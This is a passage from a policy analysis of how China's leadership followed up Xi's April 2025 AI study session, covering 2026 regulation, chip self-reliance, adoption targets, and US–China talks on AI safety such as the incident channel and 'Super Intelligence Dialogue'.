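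MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that warns of extinction from AI, joins parts of two sentences from the same passage to present it as a warning that AI could escape human control. Xinhua's commentary two days after the speech is milder. It also warns that loss of control could harm human welfare, but the dangers it spells out are algorithmic bias, information bubbles and misuse of data. As proof that China has followed through, Xinhua cites the amended Cybersecurity Law and special rules for generative AI, though the generative AI rules date from 2023.

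A speech from July 2026 is limited evidence of what Xi meant fifteen months earlier. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, thinks China's leaders changed their position as Chinese models improved. While those models lagged behind the frontier, leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. As the models caught up, China had more reason to show that it shared foreign concerns, particularly if it wanted to lead on global governance. If Lu is right, Xi may have started to worry about loss of control only after the study session, or may have mentioned it in the speech partly for his foreign audience.

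The second possibility is less likely because Xi had also raised loss of control at home, in his January 2026 speech to the Politburo. He probably asked for a general warning system in April 2025 and later became more specific about which risks it should detect. The July speech is strong evidence against the view that AI safety in China means only the safety of the regime, but much weaker evidence that Xi was thinking about loss of control in April 2025.

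The Politburo's study session of 28 November 2025 also counts against the social-stability reading. The session was about controlling the internet, so it would have been a natural occasion for Xi to warn about AI if he saw it mainly as a threat to public order. According to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), he said that technologies such as AI and big data brought "new challenges" for governing the internet but also provided useful conditions for it, and he encouraged their development. CSET comments in its translation that Xi seems to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the party's control online.

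"New challenges" is much milder than "unprecedented risks and challenges", which suggests that Xi had more than online speech in mind in April. He may also have been calmer about speech because the party already had rules for it. The November readout doesn't show what the other risks were.

### Regulation in 2026

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Regulators were applying the idea of loss of control to products already on the market, where it means something closer to malfunction than to the takeover described in the 2024 framework.

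Framework 3.0 followed in September. Both earlier versions included loss of control risks, although Thorbecke writes that 3.0 "explicitly adds" them. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the new version extends to agents.

The same article reports that the CAC sanctioned apps that year, including Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) likewise attributes that year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements and new rules for particular industries. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark that was also aimed at everyday problems, such as data leaks and false answers.

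China may be preparing a broader AI law. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into AI legislation, and by November an official at the state planning agency had announced plans for laws covering AI's full life cycle. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, says the laws would cover data, computing power and algorithms, but gives no text or timetable. If they require tests for dangerous abilities, Singer's forecast will look correct but early.

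### Chips, computing power and adoption

Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes provincial leaders rushing, within about a week of the session, to show at least verbal support for Xi's call for self-reliance.

The government's largest follow-up was the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. It set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In Shanghai, Xi praised the initiative and valued the core industries of China's "smart economy" at one trillion yuan or more, a measure of their size rather than of state spending.

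The plan fits Kristy Loke's view that China hopes to compete by using AI widely. AEI, an American think tank, also concluded from the April session that Beijing put adoption ahead of AGI. But the session did not necessarily lead to the plan. Officials had been promoting AI in industry since at least 2018.

Progress on chips is harder to judge. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the party-run Global Times, asserts that independent innovation has kept AI development firmly in China's own hands. It cites a Shanghai science park whose hundreds of chip companies make up about a fifth of the national industry. This doesn't show how many advanced AI chips China can make or how far its developers still depend on foreign ones. American restrictions were also pushing China towards self-reliance, as Fortune (2026) notes, and would have done so without the study session.

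The government has therefore clearly done more to carry out the part of the April speech on adoption than any other part. The cabinet issued an adoption plan with numerical targets within four months, but after nineteen months the safety passage had still not led to a law with new duties for AI developers. Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Xi has since spoken more strongly about risk, but in practice development still gets more weight.

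## What did the session mean for US–China talks on AI safety?

Xi ended his remarks at the session with a paragraph on international cooperation that did not mention the United States. Some specialists still saw his description of AI as an "international public good" as an opening for shared rules on AI safety. Others thought he was bidding for influence in the developing world.

### A public good for whom?

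Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good is something that everyone can benefit from and that one person's use does not diminish, such as clean air. The reasoning is that AI disasters could cross borders, so a country that prevents one also protects others. The ChinaTalk contributor notes that the same language later appeared in a 2024 statement by scientists, including Xue, at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

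Scott Singer, who traces Xi's phrase to the Venice statement, argued in the DigiChina forum that ideas developed internationally could enter Chinese policy. He thought this might create "narrow but viable pathways" to shared norms and standards even as the US and China competed harder.

The ChinaTalk contributor objects that Xi meant the benefits of AI, not protection from its dangers, and thinks Xi most likely wanted common rules so that Chinese AI could spread abroad easily and without a backlash.

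The contributor also objects that Xi said "international" (国际), not "global" (全球), the word that Xinhua used in its English report and Singer quoted. The contributor takes "global" to mean the world as a whole and "international" to mean dealings between nations, which can favour some over others. On this reading, which the contributor calls cynical, Xi was telling developing countries that they would get a good deal if they worked with China on AI.

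The objection about benefits is convincing because it is based on what the whole paragraph is about. The objection about "international" is weaker, since a government can use the word without planning to favour some countries over others. Neither objection rules out talks with Washington, and the contributor acknowledges that Xi's wording is vague enough to allow them.

Helen Toner correctly predicted in the DigiChina forum that help for the Global South would remain a theme of Chinese AI policy as the United States gave up its leading international role. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China pitched the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American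 companies dominate. Two months later Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which is close to what the ChinaTalk contributor expected.

### Why Xi's motives matter for the talks

If Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe, they and the Americans can both gain from the same precautions. A terrorist could use a model from either country against the other, so neither government can protect itself alone. If Chinese leaders mainly want chips and international standing, they might talk about safety to win relief from export controls or to look like the responsible power. They would then have little reason to accept any precaution that required a large sacrifice.

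The first official US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, is the main precedent supporting the more suspicious view. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese government sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, and the meeting achieved little.

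Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expressed a similar suspicion two years later. He said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

But motives are a poor guide to what talks will produce. A government that fears disaster may still demand something in return for precautions it would have taken anyway, and one that cares only about its standing may keep a promise to avoid embarrassment. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". If she is right, even proof that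 Xi feared catastrophe in April 2025 would not have been a good reason to expect much cooperation.

### The case for narrow talks on testing

Singer published his proposal on 13 May 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. He thought the chances were much better than in 2024, for two reasons. Frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. China had also begun to invest more in safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

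Singer wanted the two governments to start by discussing how to test models. Testing methods are immature and mostly not standardised, and a model can change after its release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix its weaknesses. They would not explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. To avoid giving away secrets, the US government would work closely with the companies that build the models, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

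He rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. He also thought a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable.

This position depends on his reading of the Chinese leadership. If both governments already take extreme risks seriously, the United States does not need to offer China anything in return for discussing them. But if Paul Triolo is right that Chinese leaders see falling behind in AI as the existential threat, talks that leave out chips would not address the danger they consider most urgent. China might still attend, but it would have less reason to contribute much.

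### From Beijing to Washington

At the May summit in Beijing, the two delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models. They planned a protocol of best practices to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting those models, according to Lawder. The planned protocol was narrower than a general agreement on AI safety, and its focus was close to the misuse risks that Singer wanted to put first.

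The next known step came on 20 September, when Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence, and gives no details. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Given the Geneva meeting, the ministry presumably meant the first in a new series. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

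Trump and Xi adopted that idea at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people, but Trump uses it for AI in general. The White House said China had agreed to the term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

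China confirmed the main points. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes statements from both governments covering the incident channel and a November dialogue. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. China's one-page statement had few details.

Trump was much less enthusiastic in public. Roytburg reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg compares Xi's statement to those made at the UN Security Council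 the day before, but Xi had already used the same words in Shanghai in July.

Critics thought the summit had achieved far too little. Jeffrey Prescott was the harshest, warning in a Carnegie commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, that people might remember the summit as a "fatal blunder". He blamed Beijing and the AI industry as well as Washington for choosing ceremony over action.

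Prescott has a point, because more ambitious proposals were available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just suggested to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Trump and Xi agreed on a two-country version of the last step without the first two. An alert channel can stop an incident from turning into a confrontation, but it does not oblige anyone to prevent the incident.

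Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, took a more positive view in the ABC News report. He thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability more durable and less dependent on the two leaders. That would be useful, but it depends on whether the officials meet and what they discuss.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

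Bessent described the dialogue's purpose most fully on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, much as Singer had proposed in May, and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

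Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese government's account, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account also reports that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

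Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders as opposites, which is only partly true. In his speech to the other APEC leaders, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). But he also told them that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). He told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which is a weak source for his exact words.

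The most specific result concerned military AI, and the evidence for it is a statement by Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement.

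Bessent's descriptions of it also differ. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should start without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. He did not explain what counted as involvement.

It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its November round. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report on his interview mentions a session or the results he had predicted, such as an exchange of testing methods.

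Washington was meanwhile tightening its chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The new rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

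### Which events separate the readings?

China's behaviour over chips is the most informative evidence of what it wants from safety talks. In Geneva, its delegation wanted relief from export controls. In 2026 China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without getting that relief, and Xi still called for coordination on safety in the week that Washington added new restrictions. If China saw safety talks only as a way to obtain chips, we would expect it to have held back.

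This is still weak evidence that Xi feared catastrophe. Roytburg notes that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests at the September summit, so he had not dropped the subject. China was also getting a longer trade truce and a plan for tariff cuts, among other things, and neither the dialogue nor the channel required it to give up much. American chips may also have become less valuable as a reward. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent says that China could buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. A country pursuing self-reliance might value a stable relationship with Washington more than another shipment of chips.

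The talks fit less well with the view that AI safety in China means only public order and the party's security. Beijing discussed incidents between states and, if Bessent is right, military decisions and misuse by terrorists. It would not have needed talks with Washington to censor chatbots. But the talks took place more than a year after the study session. By then, Chinese models had improved and Chinese officials had become more specific about loss of control, so the talks are better evidence of the leadership's concerns in 2026 than of Xi's in April 2025.

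Xi's statements about human control are consistent with every reading. He could have made them because he was worried, because they contrasted well with Trump's, or because Chinese diplomats had been saying much the same since 2023. The incident channel is similarly uninformative, because the Americans proposed it and because two rivals with no interest in AI safety might still want a way to explain that a cyberattack was an accident.

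Trump publicly opposed new rules, so the lack of a stronger agreement is not evidence against Singer's view of Xi. The study session also deserves little credit for what the two sides did agree. Xinhua's accounts of the New York and Shenzhen meetings do not mention it, and the hacking abilities of new models gave both governments a more immediate reason to talk. At most, Xi's remarks probably made it easier for Chinese officials to discuss AI risks with foreigners.

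A working session on testing would reveal more about China's motives than another summit. If China sent technical experts and let them discuss its own models' test results while US chip controls were still in place, that would be hard to explain as bargaining. A meeting where Chinese diplomats asked about chips would be much like the Geneva talks.
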